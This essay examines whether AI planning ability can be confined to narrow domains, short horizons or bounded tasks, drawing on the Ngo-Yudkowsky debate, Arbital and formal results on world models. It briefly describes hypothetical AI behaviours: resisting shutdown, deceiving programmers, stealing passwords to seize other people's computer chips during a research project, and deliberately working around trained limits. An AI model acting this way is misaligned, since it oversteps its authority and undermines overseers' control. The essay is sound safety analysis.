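# Can Planning Ability in AI Be Confined to Narrow Domains, Short Horizons or Bounded Tasks?

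## What would it mean to confine a planner?

In consequentialist planning, a system predicts what each available action would lead to, compares the predicted outcomes, and takes the action whose outcome ranks highest. Route-finding software does this when it compares travel times and picks a road, and so does a person who leaves home early to catch a train. "Consequentialism" is also the name of the ethical theory that actions are right or wrong because of their results, but a planner doesn't need to hold any moral view.

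Planning ability is useful because a system that can work out how to bring about an outcome may find ways that nobody foresaw. In a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system, it could be dangerous for much the same reason. Some researchers therefore hope to confine this ability. A confined planner would plan very well about one subject, over a short period or within a limited task, but not beyond that.

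Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), contrasts a chess program with a person. A program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist planner, because it picks each move for where it expects the game to go, but it forecasts only what happens on the board. A person can foresee that a move will win a game and with it a tournament, and that the prize money will pay for a rental car to drive to the supermarket for milk. This chain crosses several domains, each a set of situations, actions and rules for how situations change, such as chess or office work. An AI system that could learn many domains and follow chains of events across them would, in Arbital's words, "start to be a consequentialist about the real world".

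### The parts of a planner

A warehouse might use software to schedule the day's deliveries, deciding which parcels go in which van, in what order, and when each van leaves. If the software is a planner, it has four parts. Its goal might be to deliver every parcel on time at the lowest cost. Its world model predicts the results of an action, for instance that a van leaving at eight by the ring road arrives at nine. Its search procedure generates candidate schedules, uses the world model to predict their results, and keeps the one that scores best against the goal. The fourth part is the set of actions it can take. It may only be able to print a schedule for the manager, or it may also be able to message drivers and hire extra vans.

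In a written debate between the AI safety researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky in 2021, Yudkowsky described problem-solving in nearly these terms, as a search for inputs that score highly when one function predicts their results and another grades them. The search can also run backward in time. In backward chaining, which Arbital describes as one of several methods, a planner starts from the parcel on the doorstep, works out what would have to happen just before that, and repeats this until it reaches something it can do now. The goal also has to specify in numbers how much better one outcome is than another, because a ranking isn't enough when forecasts are uncertain. For example, the scheduler may have to choose between a plan that is nearly sure to deliver most parcels and one that will probably deliver all of them but might deliver none.

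"World model" is the loosest of these terms. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and several other things, and adds that a model need capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. For planning, the relevant model is whatever part of the system predicts the results of actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model precisely as any estimate, with bounded error, of the probability that the environment moves from one state to another when the agent takes a given action.

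Developers could limit any of the four parts without changing the other three. A scheduler whose model contains only roads and vans cannot predict how the manager will react to a schedule, however thorough its search. If its model included the manager but its only possible action was printing schedules, it could still choose what to print for the effect on the manager. A planner built from separable parts may also be retargetable, meaning that developers can make it pursue a different goal by changing only the part that specifies the goal. If they replaced "lowest cost" with "least fuel", the same model and search would still work.

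### Goal-like behaviour without forecasts

Some things act as if they were planning but make no predictions. Arbital calls this pseudoconsequentialism. Roughly speaking, a spider spins a web in order to catch prey, but neither the spider nor natural selection needs to have predicted the catch. The behaviour persists because webs caught prey in the past and the spiders that spun them left more offspring. Likewise, a program that has learned the video game Pong may just repeat paddle movements that won before, and a rat that knows a maze may just repeat a series of turns.

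The difference shows when conditions change. Natural selection did not respond at once to birth control, and human genes are still the ones an older environment favoured. In the warehouse, a program that had stored the most successful past schedule for each weekday would look like a planner until a bridge closed. It would then keep sending vans to the bridge, while a planner whose model included the closure would send them by another route.

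Flexible behaviour does not establish that a system is planning. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of some well-known arguments about AI risk, describes a hypothetical rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. If experimenters then start the rat six steps away and it still walks to the lever and presses it, the rat is steering, in the sense that it brings about the same outcome from different starting points. But it might be following a heuristic, a stored rule such as "approach the lever, then press", without working out the consequences of its actions.

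How well a system can be confined depends a good deal on which kind it is. Pseudoconsequentialist behaviour works roughly as far as the conditions that shaped it still hold, whereas a planner can be effective wherever its forecasts are good. A pseudoconsequentialist process can also produce a planner. According to Arbital, natural selection has no foresight, yet it optimised for reproduction so hard that it eventually produced humans, who do plan. A training process without foresight might likewise produce a system that plans.

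### How training shapes a planner

A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. A policy can be as simple as a lookup table or can involve a long search. In most current systems, the policy comes from a neural network, a large web of simple computing units whose connection strengths change during training.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely in similar situations. The warehouse software might earn a point for each parcel that arrives on time and lose points for using fuel. Training is often split into episodes, which are separate runs with a definite end, such as one simulated day of deliveries.

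How much the future counts depends on the discount factor, written γ. In the standard set-up, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, lays out, the system learns to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward matters. With γ at 0.9, the hundredth reward from now counts for about 0.00003 of its face value; with γ at 0.99, it counts for about 0.37. In tasks that always end after a finite number of steps, γ can simply be 1.

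Language models, by contrast, acquire broad knowledge in pretraining, when a neural network learns to predict the text in a huge and varied collection. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to particular uses through further training, using worked examples or reinforcement learning. Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or an email account. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to propose the next step. A warehouse scheduler built this way would start with knowledge of road traffic, as well as of managers, employment law and persuasion.

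The goal of such an agent often comes from the request it receives. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* uses the phrase "Consequentialist Planning" more narrowly, for the claim that training will by default give a system lasting preferences of its own, and that the system will choose its outputs to satisfy them. These preferences would be the same in every context and concern what happens after the training episode ends. The essay doubts this claim. It describes a system that plans how to get a user to next Thursday's meeting on one occasion and plans a piece of scientific research on another, with no goal that carries over. Under the broader definition, the system is a consequentialist planner both times. Confinement is about how far a system is able to plan, which is a separate matter from whether it has standing goals.

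### Domain, horizon and scope

A limit on domain would keep the delivery scheduler planning only about deliveries. A limit on horizon would restrict how far ahead, in steps or in time, consequences affect its choices, so it might plan for today and disregard tomorrow. A limit on scope would restrict how much of the world the task asks it to change and how hard it should try, so the task might cover only this warehouse's vans and call for a reasonable effort.

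Limiting a planner's domain, scope or horizon does not necessarily limit the other two. A scheduler whose scope is today's forty parcels could still draw on several domains if it persuaded a customer to accept an evening delivery. One confined to the domain of road logistics could have a vast scope if it rerouted every van in the country. A planner with a horizon of one day could still change a great deal within that day.

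With each limit, people can also mean quite different things when they call a system limited.

| Limit | It cannot plan beyond the limit | Nobody asks it to | Training does not reward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain: deliveries | Its world model contains roads, vans and parcels, and cannot predict what people will do | It could predict people's reactions, but every request concerns deliveries | Only delivery results ever earned reward |
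| Horizon: today | It has no way to estimate what today's choices will mean for later days | It could plan a whole season, but the manager wants today's schedule | Every episode ends at midnight, and no choice gains or loses reward for later results |
| Scope: own vans, reasonable effort | It can neither act on anything beyond its own vans nor work out how to affect it indirectly | The request is to use the existing vans and stop once 95% of parcels will arrive on time | Reward stops rising at 95%, and hiring outside vans costs points |

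A system that cannot plan past a limit stays within it no matter who uses it, but a system that can plan further and has not been asked to may do so as soon as someone words the request differently.

The last column is the hardest to interpret. *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo's 2020 essay series, distinguishes the objective for which designers build or select a system from any goal the system itself has, which may differ. Ngo argues that agents always train in small-scale environments but may apply what they learn there at larger scales. For example, some people care about events several centuries away, although evolution never noticeably favoured people who did. He also argues that goal-directed agency is a set of capabilities that will not arise unless training selects for them. A lack of reward for long-range planning is therefore some evidence that a system cannot do it,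 though well short of proof.

Limiting how far ahead a system looks does not necessarily stop it from acting for the long run. Barto explains that a system can act optimally by predicting only one step ahead if it has learned an accurate value for each state. This value is the total reward expected from that state onwards if the system acts as well as possible. The system then only has to choose the action with the best combination of immediate reward and next-state value, because the next state's value already includes all later rewards. For example, a scheduler that has learned the values of different van positions might consider only where its vans will be tonight and still be preparing for next week.

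A mathematical result from Richens and colleagues bears on what a really short horizon would involve. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, and that succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. The agent's choices between alternatives then reveal its environment's transition probabilities. For a transition whose true probability is P, the error is at most

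√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and an optimal agent, that bound is 0.1 when n is 51. Competence at long sequences of sub-goals therefore requires an accurate world model, whatever the agent's design. If an agent is optimal only at bringing about the next state, its choices put no useful bound on those probabilities. Such an agent might still have a world model that it acquired in some other way, such as pretraining. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully. Skill in the warehouse would imply a model of the warehouse, but would not show what the system could predict about anything outside it.

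In practice, "confined" will usually mean confined to some extent. Ngo's series treats planning, concern for consequences and scale as separate spectra. It puts a GPS navigator a little way along the spectrum of concern for consequences because the navigator reroutes drivers around congestion. A question-answering system might consider only plans that split a question into smaller questions.

### Why the answer matters

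If confinement works, people could have very capable systems for engineering or mathematics that could not plan against them. According to Arbital, some of the most worrying strategies an AI system might adopt, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving its programmers, arise from some degree of consequentialism combined with some understanding of the relevant domains. To deceive a programmer by planning, a system has to predict what the programmer will come to believe. A system that planned molecules or proofs superbly but could not make such predictions would lack the understanding it needs to plan the deception.

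Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2021 about how likely that is. Ngo's intuition was that an AI system could become far better than any human at proving theorems without having any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky would have liked to use a powerful system for engineering while keeping it away from detailed modelling of human psychology. But he replied that such abilities are less separate than they look, because steering towards one kind of outcome takes largely the same skill as steering towards others.

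Confining a planner would also make it less useful. Arbital predicts that some attempts to remove consequentialism for safety's sake will face this trade-off. It gives the example of systems that only answer questions, since many proposals for using them involve asking for a plan, which people then carry out. Ngo's series argues that the broader the task, the more commercially valuable an AI system is if it can work out methods that nobody trained it to use. A warehouse owner, for example, may well pay extra for a scheduler that can also persuade a reluctant supplier.

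## Is skill at steering outcomes one general ability?

Yudkowsky's claim that different kinds of steering take largely the same skill comes from a view about how minds solve hard problems. He explained this view piecemeal in his 2021 debate with Ngo, and asked readers not to present any one part of what he said there as his main argument. The part relevant to confining planning ability is roughly as follows.

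1. Hard problems break up into many subproblems.
2. An easy way to solve many subproblems is to use patterns of thinking that overlap, and whatever these patterns have in common works on all of the subproblems.
3. A training process that tries out many ways of solving problems will usually come across the shared patterns before it finds a separate solution for each problem.
4. Humans are an example. They prove theorems by reusing reasoning that evolved for chipping stone handaxes and dealing with other people.
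5. A system that becomes good enough at one hard thing is therefore close to being good at others, whether or not anyone wanted that.

A proof changes nothing in the world, but Yudkowsky pointed out that human mathematicians still pursue goals all the time. They look for a smaller theorem that would help with the larger one, then try to prove it. A delivery scheduler sets intermediate goals in much the same way when it first works out which van can reach the far side of town and then fills in the other stops.

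Yudkowsky illustrated the conclusion with cars. It would be very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Developers might train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but they could not expect it to lack the ability just because every car in its training was red. This would be true even if the system never drove a blue car or thought about one. Yudkowsky accepted that someone could in principle design a driver that was helpless with blue cars, but he thought the first good red-car driver to come out of training would probably be able to drive blue cars too.

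The example shows what it would mean for two skills to be close, but not which skills are. Paint doesn't affect how a car handles, but proving theorems and persuading people differ in substance, since a prover works with rules that somebody has written down completely and a persuader has to guess what another person believes. Yudkowsky answered that people who don't know what theorem proving involves will predictably imagine it as more separate from other skills than it is. Ngo replied that ignorance also causes the opposite mistake, because people lump together abilities whose mechanisms they don't understand. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of the visual and auditory parts of the brain would be too quick to assume that any sentient creature must both see and hear. So the fact that nobody yet knows how these abilities work doesn't much support either side.

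### The shallow prover

Yudkowsky conceded that a "shallow mind" might prove a theorem only mildly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory. It would memorise a great many fairly simple patterns by practising against itself and combine them with a very deep search, without needing to understand mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out. Ngo was imagining a more ambitious system that understood mathematics more deeply than any human and perhaps understood nothing else.

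In a later comment on the Ngo and Yudkowsky debate, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before AI became catastrophically dangerous, but not with something designing molecular machines. Such a proof would support confinement only if the system that produced it had no comparable skill at anything else, so a proof by a general-purpose model would not count.

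The concession also limits the fifth premise. If a shallow prover is possible, a task's difficulty does not by itself determine how much general skill it requires. A system may be able to make up for shallow patterns with memory and computing power, at least where a machine can check every step.

### Why are humans so general?

The fourth premise relies on human history. *General intelligence*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, contrasts humans with bees and beavers, which build hives and dams by instinct. A human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb inside it. The human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but something about it lets people learn many domains for which they have no instinct.

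People almost certainly do mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes, but any species that could do mathematics without having evolved to do it would have to do the same. Human mathematicians therefore show that one kind of mind can both prove theorems and manipulate people, but not that a system trained on theorems from the start would also learn to manipulate people.

Ngo offered two reasons why human generality might be unusual. One is that the genome can pass on very little knowledge, so every child has to learn about the world afresh, and evolution favoured brains that were good at learning unfamiliar things. A neural network is under no such pressure, since it keeps what it learns in its connection strengths. The claim about the genome is disputable, because much of the human genome seems to have no function, which suggests it has room for more information. But natural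 selection has to protect each useful stretch from mutation, which may still limit how much information the genome can hold.

Yudkowsky accepted the point about the genome. He later said that a theorem prover would probably generalise more slowly if its designers kept to memorised patterns with a separate search and imposed no equivalent of the genetic bottleneck. This concession is significant because it means a system's generality depends partly on how it learns, not only on what it can do.

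Ngo's other reason was that humans evolved in environments where they had to survive all day and compete with each other. Running a company takes long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods, and he thought mathematics takes much less of these. An AI system trained to answer questions would lack many of the traits needed to pursue goals in the physical world, because its training would have done little to reward them. For a system that designs molecular machines, he proposed asking how much extra reward it would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering.

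Yudkowsky replied that humans developed nuclear power, though evolution never rewarded them for building power stations, because the genes that helped them make handaxes and scheme against rivals also built minds capable of nuclear physics. He speculated that the need to outwit other people produced an ability to model minds, and that people's intelligence became more general when they applied this ability to themselves. If so, abilities can arise as side effects. But which ones arise would depend on what the environment rewarded, and a set of mathematics problems contains no rivals to outwit. Yudkowsky's account gives social competition a large part in making humans general, so it fits Ngo's explanation better than he acknowledged.

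### Can a system have just a little of it?

Much of the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky is about whether a system can have just a little causal reasoning. Ngo thought that systems could have a little or a lot of the ability to work out how to affect the world, and that the difference might depend on their training data. A system with only a little might know many ways of making things happen without understanding them deeply, and would fail in situations mildly different from those in its data. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the facilities a system needs to do any causal reasoning at all. He compared this to asking the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine, which he said is not much easier than asking it for a million.

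The vaccine comparison works where the first unit requires nearly all of the machinery. Cooking is different, because someone can learn to boil an egg and still be far from able to run a restaurant. In notes written after the first conversations and published with Yudkowsky in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo argued that there is a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. To memorise more patterns, he reasoned, a system has to understand them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually develops a world model. Ngo admitted that he adopted this view only after seeing language models succeed.

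In 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that adding more layers to systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would not be enough to produce general intelligence. Language models have since become capable agents, which favours Ngo's account of how generality develops. But this may not make planning ability easier to confine. If memorising enough patterns slowly turns into general understanding, a developer who wants a very capable but narrow system has no obvious point at which to stop training.

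Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in a follow-up to the Ngo and Yudkowsky debate, agreed that plans with a very large impact require consequentialist reasoning. He expected heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to such reasoning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right that the change is gradual, training might produce several domain-specific steering abilities, each covering mostly actions from its own domain, instead of one complete ability that covers every possible action.

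In the same exchange, Yudkowsky described how abilities from separate domains might combine in a system trained on video games, puzzles, robotics tasks and a huge amount of text. The games would improve its planning, the variety of tasks would teach it to combine what it knows, and the text would give it implicit knowledge of the people who wrote it. Eventually the system would learn that some of its problems involve people and begin to account for them in its plans. Yudkowsky compared this to *Super Mario Brothers*, where a player has to understand how the enemies move. Humans are far more complicated, but they would play the same role in the system's plans. Shah thought something like this would happen eventually, though perhaps not so quickly.

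However, the scenario starts with extremely broad training. It explains how a system that already knows about games, machines and people could begin to plan across all of them, but gives no reason to expect the same from a system trained only on delivery routes.

### How a general search could work

The phrase "patterns that overlap" is still rather vague. A more definite candidate is general-purpose search, a procedure that accepts any goal from a broad class and returns a plan for reaching it. It doesn't have to solve every possible problem, which would take any real machine far too long.

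People and good algorithms search for a plan by starting with whichever constraint leaves the fewest options and filling in the details later. To plan a van's route to ten customers, for example, they might start with the one customer who is only at home before nine. This avoids listing every complete plan and checking each one, which would be inefficient because the van can visit the ten customers in 3,628,800 different orders.

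A general-purpose search is retargetable by definition, because it takes its goal as an input. This is useful even to a system with a single final goal. Suppose a planner has to get a parcel from London to Edinburgh, and it would help to find a good route to a depot near Leeds first. If its search procedure accepts any destination, the planner can reuse it for this smaller problem, but if Edinburgh is built in, the planner needs a separate procedure. Training for one narrow purpose might therefore favour a search that can take many goals.

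Efficient search also needs heuristics, and heuristics usually work only in particular settings. This looks like an obstacle to generality, but there are general ways of producing them. The best understood is to relax the problem by ignoring some of its constraints. If a van could drive through buildings, the shortest route to a customer would be a straight line, and no real route can be shorter than that. A standard route-finding algorithm called A* makes use of this fact. For each junction n, it calculates

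f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the shortest distance it has found from the depot to the junction, and h(n) is the straight-line distance from there to the customer. If reaching a junction takes 6 km and the customer is another 5 km away in a straight line, continuing from there will take at least 11 km in total. A planner that already knows a 10 km route can abandon every such continuation without tracing any of them.

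Relaxation also works on problems unrelated to roads. A manager planning a project might ignore everything except the deadlines, find a rough order for the work, and then add back the limits on money and staff. Relaxation is therefore a general method for generating heuristics, although it may not be the only one or the one a neural network would learn.

Many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal, because the same few constraints apply to every goal in an environment. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with any destination on a road map but is useless for calming an angry customer. A search that relies on such heuristics would be general across goals within one domain but might fail outside it. Only the ability to generate new heuristics would carry over to a new domain, and then only if the system had a model of that domain whose constraints it could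 relax.

### Would training find the general method?

Training tends to favour compact solutions, which is one reason to expect it to find general search. Suppose a network has N adjustable numbers, each with two possible settings, and implements a certain policy whenever k particular numbers have the right values. The other N − k can have any values, so a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all possible networks implement the policy. If a rival policy performs equally well but needs 20 fewer correct values, about a million times as many networks implement it. A training process that picked at random among the successful networks would nearly always pick one with the more compact policy. Real training doesn't pick at random, but it seems to favour simple patterns, which would help explain why large networks learn anything beyond their training examples.

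Compactness does not always favour planning, though. Suppose that stored rules for one kind of problem take up h units of a network's capacity. A general search procedure takes up S units once, and then m more for each kind of problem. With n kinds of problem, separate rules cost nh and general search costs S + nm, so search is more compact only if

n > S / (h − m).

If S is 1,000, h is 60 and m is 10, general search is more compact than stored rules only when the network trains on more than 20 kinds of problem. These figures are invented to show how the result depends on n, the number of kinds of problem. The compactness argument predicts general search in systems that train on a wide variety of problems, but it may well predict stored rules in a system that trains on a narrow range.

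The size of S is also uncertain. The philosophical note *general intelligence is not that definite* argues that intelligence is already very rich even in a single reasonably smart mind. If so, there may be no small core of general planning for training to find. Compactness also leaves out running time. Search must be rerun for each decision, while a stored rule gives an answer almost immediately, so storing answers can be better for a network with little time per step, even when they take up more room.

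The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, restates the case for planning over memorisation. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, it compares two people who have just moved to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, and Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere and can also avoid rush-hour traffic. *The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, argues that planning was useful before evolution reached human intelligence, because even a little planning gives an animal an advantage, and a little more adds to it. If a mouse's brain were no more flexible than a spider's, it would have stayed small, which uses less energy.

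This answers the objection that planning is useful only once it is complete, and it brings Yudkowsky closer to the gradual picture that Ngo and Shah had defended. But Beth's map covers only one town. She would be better than Alice at driving to a new address there and, the supplement suggests, at designing streets for another town, but nothing in the comparison would make her better at selling houses.

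### From memorised plans to planning on the fly

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, a 2024 dialogue between an AI safety researcher named Matt and a colleague, discusses this gap between planning in one area and planning everywhere. Their example is a system that can complete a six-month research project in machine learning. Halfway through, it runs short of computer chips, and the question is whether it would think to search for passwords and take over someone else's chips.

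Matt thought a system that learns from human examples might learn to combine humanlike tactics in new ways, but might not come up with stealing chips if that was never among the tactics. His colleague suggested thinking of a range of algorithms. At one end, a program repeats an exact sequence of actions. At the other, it works out every action on the spot by reasoning backward from a target outcome. In between, programs memorise increasingly abstract patterns and can deal with increasingly unfamiliar situations. Matt agreed that he was imagining a system somewhat towards the memorising end.

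He added that one system could fall at several points on this range. It might choose chess moves by looking ahead and jokes by repeating ones it had heard. He also distinguished how much a system knows from how much of that knowledge it uses in planning. A system could know how to take over a server without ever considering this as a step in its research, much as an accountant may know how embezzlement works without ever considering it as a way to make money.

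His colleague thought this separation would be harder to maintain in more capable systems. Researchers constantly have to notice what they don't know, find it out and use it in the rest of the plan. A system that had practised this in thousands of different contexts would have learned to extend the range of things it could plan about. The colleague claimed that any really novel six-month project would have more than ten parts that were further from the training data than the plan to get more chips, and Matt had no ready refutation.

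He did question whether the ability to use knowledge is as uniform as this suggests. Some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, cannot name her son. Such a model could more easily plan a trick on Cruise that involved his mother than a trick on his mother that involved him. His colleague replied that strategies for finding missing knowledge, such as thinking of places to look, don't depend on what the knowledge is about.

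They disagreed about trained limits for a similar reason. Matt suggested that training a system to do research in the style of one scientist would probably lead it to overlook some effective strategies. His colleague thought that a system that worked for months and read other people's research might notice the gap and deliberately correct it. A limit that makes a planner less effective is another obstacle to its goal. This is a serious problem for confining systems through trained habits, but it arises only in systems that can examine their own methods and have a reason to improve them.

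In these exchanges, Matt and his colleague had different ideas of what it means to become more capable. His colleague thought a more capable system would generally search more and rely less on memory, since memory helps least with obstacles that nobody has met before. Matt thought a system could become more capable by memorising better evaluations and habits. For example, a chess program with excellent learned judgements of positions plays far better than one with crude judgements, even if both search in the same way. *Book Review*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly observes that outside narrow domains like games, people do more predicting and less steering than one might think.

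Neither could settle how far a learned pattern will generalize, because that depends on which patterns a given learning method picks up most easily. Researchers would have to find out by looking inside networks and by testing how much training on one task helps with others.

### General architecture, accumulated content

An older version of this dispute, about where ability comes from, arose in 2008 when Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky broadly put more weight on having the right general architecture, and Hanson on accumulating many separate pieces of knowledge and skill. By Yudkowsky's later account, Hanson expected developers to have to train systems on many specific domains, with little carrying over between them. Yudkowsky had replied that people can design cars even though the human brain has a visual cortex but no car-design cortex.

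Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3 as clear evidence for his view, because its architecture was simpler than he had expected a general system to need and it generalised more widely than he had argued such systems would. Ngo agreed that it supported Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. But he also thought it was some evidence against Yudkowsky's further claim that reasoning is closely tied to pursuing outcomes, since GPT-3 could do several reasoning tasks but was poor at acting on its own.

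GPT-3 doesn't clearly show that content is unimportant, because it learned from text on practically every subject, and its breadth may owe as much to that text as to its architecture. A general architecture also doesn't guarantee a general planner, since developers can train the same type of network on text from the whole internet or only on delivery records. Yudkowsky was right that one learning method can work in many domains, but it doesn't follow that skill learned in one domain will appear in the others.

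### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some people object that general skill is mathematically impossible, citing the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose there are three possible plans, and each one either works or fails, which makes eight possible worlds. In exactly six of those worlds, a planner that tries two different plans will find one that works, however it chooses them, even if the first result guides its second choice. Averaged over all possible problems of this kind, no search method beats any other.

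Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem to argue that no system can be good at everything computable. If a system with finite energy spread it over infinitely many tasks, each task would get practically none. They also deny that humans are general, noting that ordinary software plays chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best human player in history. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected to this line of argument, saying that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with realistic limits on all three, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

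Even if the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a planner that is good at every possible problem, this may not help confinement much. The theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including those in which success follows no pattern. The problems that people and AI systems actually face have a lot in common. Causes come before effects, similar actions tend to have similar results, and time and money are limited. A planner that uses these regularities can do well in every domain that matters to people while doing no better than chance across all conceivable problems. Humans, for example, can do engineering, persuasion and warfare, although they can handle only a tiny fraction of conceivable problems.

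The theorem does support the point that good performance requires assumptions about the problems a system will face. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that a specialised system will typically beat a general one of the same size at the specialist's own task. That gives developers a reason to build specialists, which helps anyone who wants planning ability confined to narrow domains. But it doesn't establish how much work it would take to turn a specialist in one domain into a specialist in another. Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that adapt quickly, and they recommend world models partly because these could help a system plan and take on tasks it never trained for.

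### Available or unavoidable?

Most of these arguments show that some learners can acquire general planning, as humans did. Subproblems in different domains have things in common, and relaxation can generate heuristics for more than one domain. But none of this establishes whether a system that becomes very good at scheduling deliveries or proving theorems must acquire general planning along the way.

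The claims about compactness and about what training finds first suggest that general planning is likely to develop when a system faces a wide variety of problems, has room for a search procedure, and has enough time to run it. These conditions probably hold for the language-model agents that companies now build for every kind of office work, but they may not hold for a system that learns only about roads and vans.

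General planning is unavoidable only if no system can reach a certain level of skill at a task without also being able to plan in other domains. None of these arguments proves that. The theorem by Richens and colleagues has roughly the form of such a proof, but it only requires an agent to have a model of the environment where it is competent.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a LessWrong essay, comes closest to claiming that generality is unavoidable. It sets out the view that general intelligence is all or nothing, so an AI can't be a genius engineer without also being a genius schemer. Yudkowsky and Soares don't go that far. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that generality comes in degrees and that there is no mature formal theory of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, considered a project to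 develop narrow AI for medical research in *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*. MIRI stopped short of saying that it was literally impossible to make such a project "merely extremely dangerous".

Ngo thought the lack of a precise theory was a reason for doubt. In the follow-up to his debate with Yudkowsky, he said he could not tell whether "consequentialism", as Yudkowsky used the word, was a sharp enough concept to support predictions, and he asked for examples of advance predictions based on it. Yudkowsky answered that this was the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity earned trust by predicting where astronomers would find Neptune, but nobody trusts probability theory for that kind of reason. The question, he said, was how we know that a real thing comes close to the abstraction. This seems a fair defence of the concept, but it leaves open how closely any particular AI system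 fits it, which a developer hoping to confine that system needs to know.

Performance alone can't show whether an AI's planning ability is general. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that excellent results on one type of task do not justify assuming broad abilities, and that strange errors do not prove a lack of general intelligence. A superb theorem prover might be a general planner that has only been given mathematics, or it might be Yudkowsky's shallow mind.

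Some alignment researchers now accept that narrow planners exist, such as a Go program that cannot reason about blackmail, and base their argument on demand for broader systems instead. They expect people sooner or later to build systems that can found a company and run it for years, or open up a new field of science, and they doubt that narrow systems will make these broader systems safe. They may be right even if confinement is technically possible, because they are predicting what people will choose to build.

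*Context-dependent consequentialism* gives an argument from research that is harder to rebut, because the task itself requires generality. A system cannot do really novel research without learning about things its developers did not foresee and then planning with what it has learned. To stay within one domain, such a system would have to keep extending its knowledge but stop at a line that may not correspond to anything in the problem. Scheduling deliveries and proving a fully stated theorem do not require this generality.

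## If search is general, does knowledge of the world limit its reach?

A system that schedules deliveries and one that plans research could use the same search procedure and differ only in what their world models cover. If so, the search procedure is already general, and any confinement would have to come from the world model.

### One search, two subjects

Breadth-first search is one of the simplest search procedures. It keeps a list of situations, or states, along with the actions that lead to each. At every step, it takes the oldest state off the list and checks whether it meets the goal. If it doesn't, the search uses the world model to find every state that one more action could lead to, and adds the new ones to the end of the list.

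Suppose a van has to get from a depot to a customer. Roads run from the depot to the market and the station, and from the station to the customer. A second problem involves only scheduling. Two vans must be loaded on time at a warehouse with one loading bay. Van A takes one hour to load and must leave by hour 3, while van B takes two hours and must leave by hour 2.

| Step | Road map | Loading bay |
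|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot: not the goal. The model returns the market and the station. | Nothing loaded at hour 0: not the goal. The model returns "A loaded at hour 1" and "B loaded at hour 2". |
| 2 | Market: not the goal. Its only road leads back to the depot. | A loaded at hour 1: not the goal. Loading B would take until hour 3, which is too late. |
| 3 | Station: not the goal. The model returns the customer. | B loaded at hour 2: not the goal. The model returns "both loaded at hour 3". |
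| 4 | Customer: goal met. Go by the station. | Both loaded: goal met. Load B, then A. |

The procedure works the same way whether a state is a place or a set of loaded vans. A programmer can switch problems by replacing the model and the goal, without changing the search. A* would also need a new estimate of how far a state is from the goal, such as the hours of loading left, but the rest of the algorithm would stay the same.

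Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver on this principle in the late 1950s. It compared the current state with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference, whatever the problem was about. Later programs, called domain-independent planners, read a file that lists the available actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes, so the same planner can route cargo or schedule a satellite's observations. But for a long time people had to write each description by hand, and the planner could plan only about what the description contained.

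This suggests the hypothesis that a planner reaches only as far as its world model. When the loading-bay search ran into van B's deadline, a human scheduler might have phoned the manager to ask for another hour. The search could not include this option, because its model never returns a state in which the manager has agreed.

### Can an agent steer well without a model?

The hypothesis would fail if a system could, for example, become good at steering people without a model of them. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to it directly. Richens and colleagues set out to test that idea mathematically.

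Their theorem concerns what they call bounded goal-conditioned agents. Given any goal of up to n sub-goals, such an agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, where n is the goal depth and δ is the agent's failure rate.

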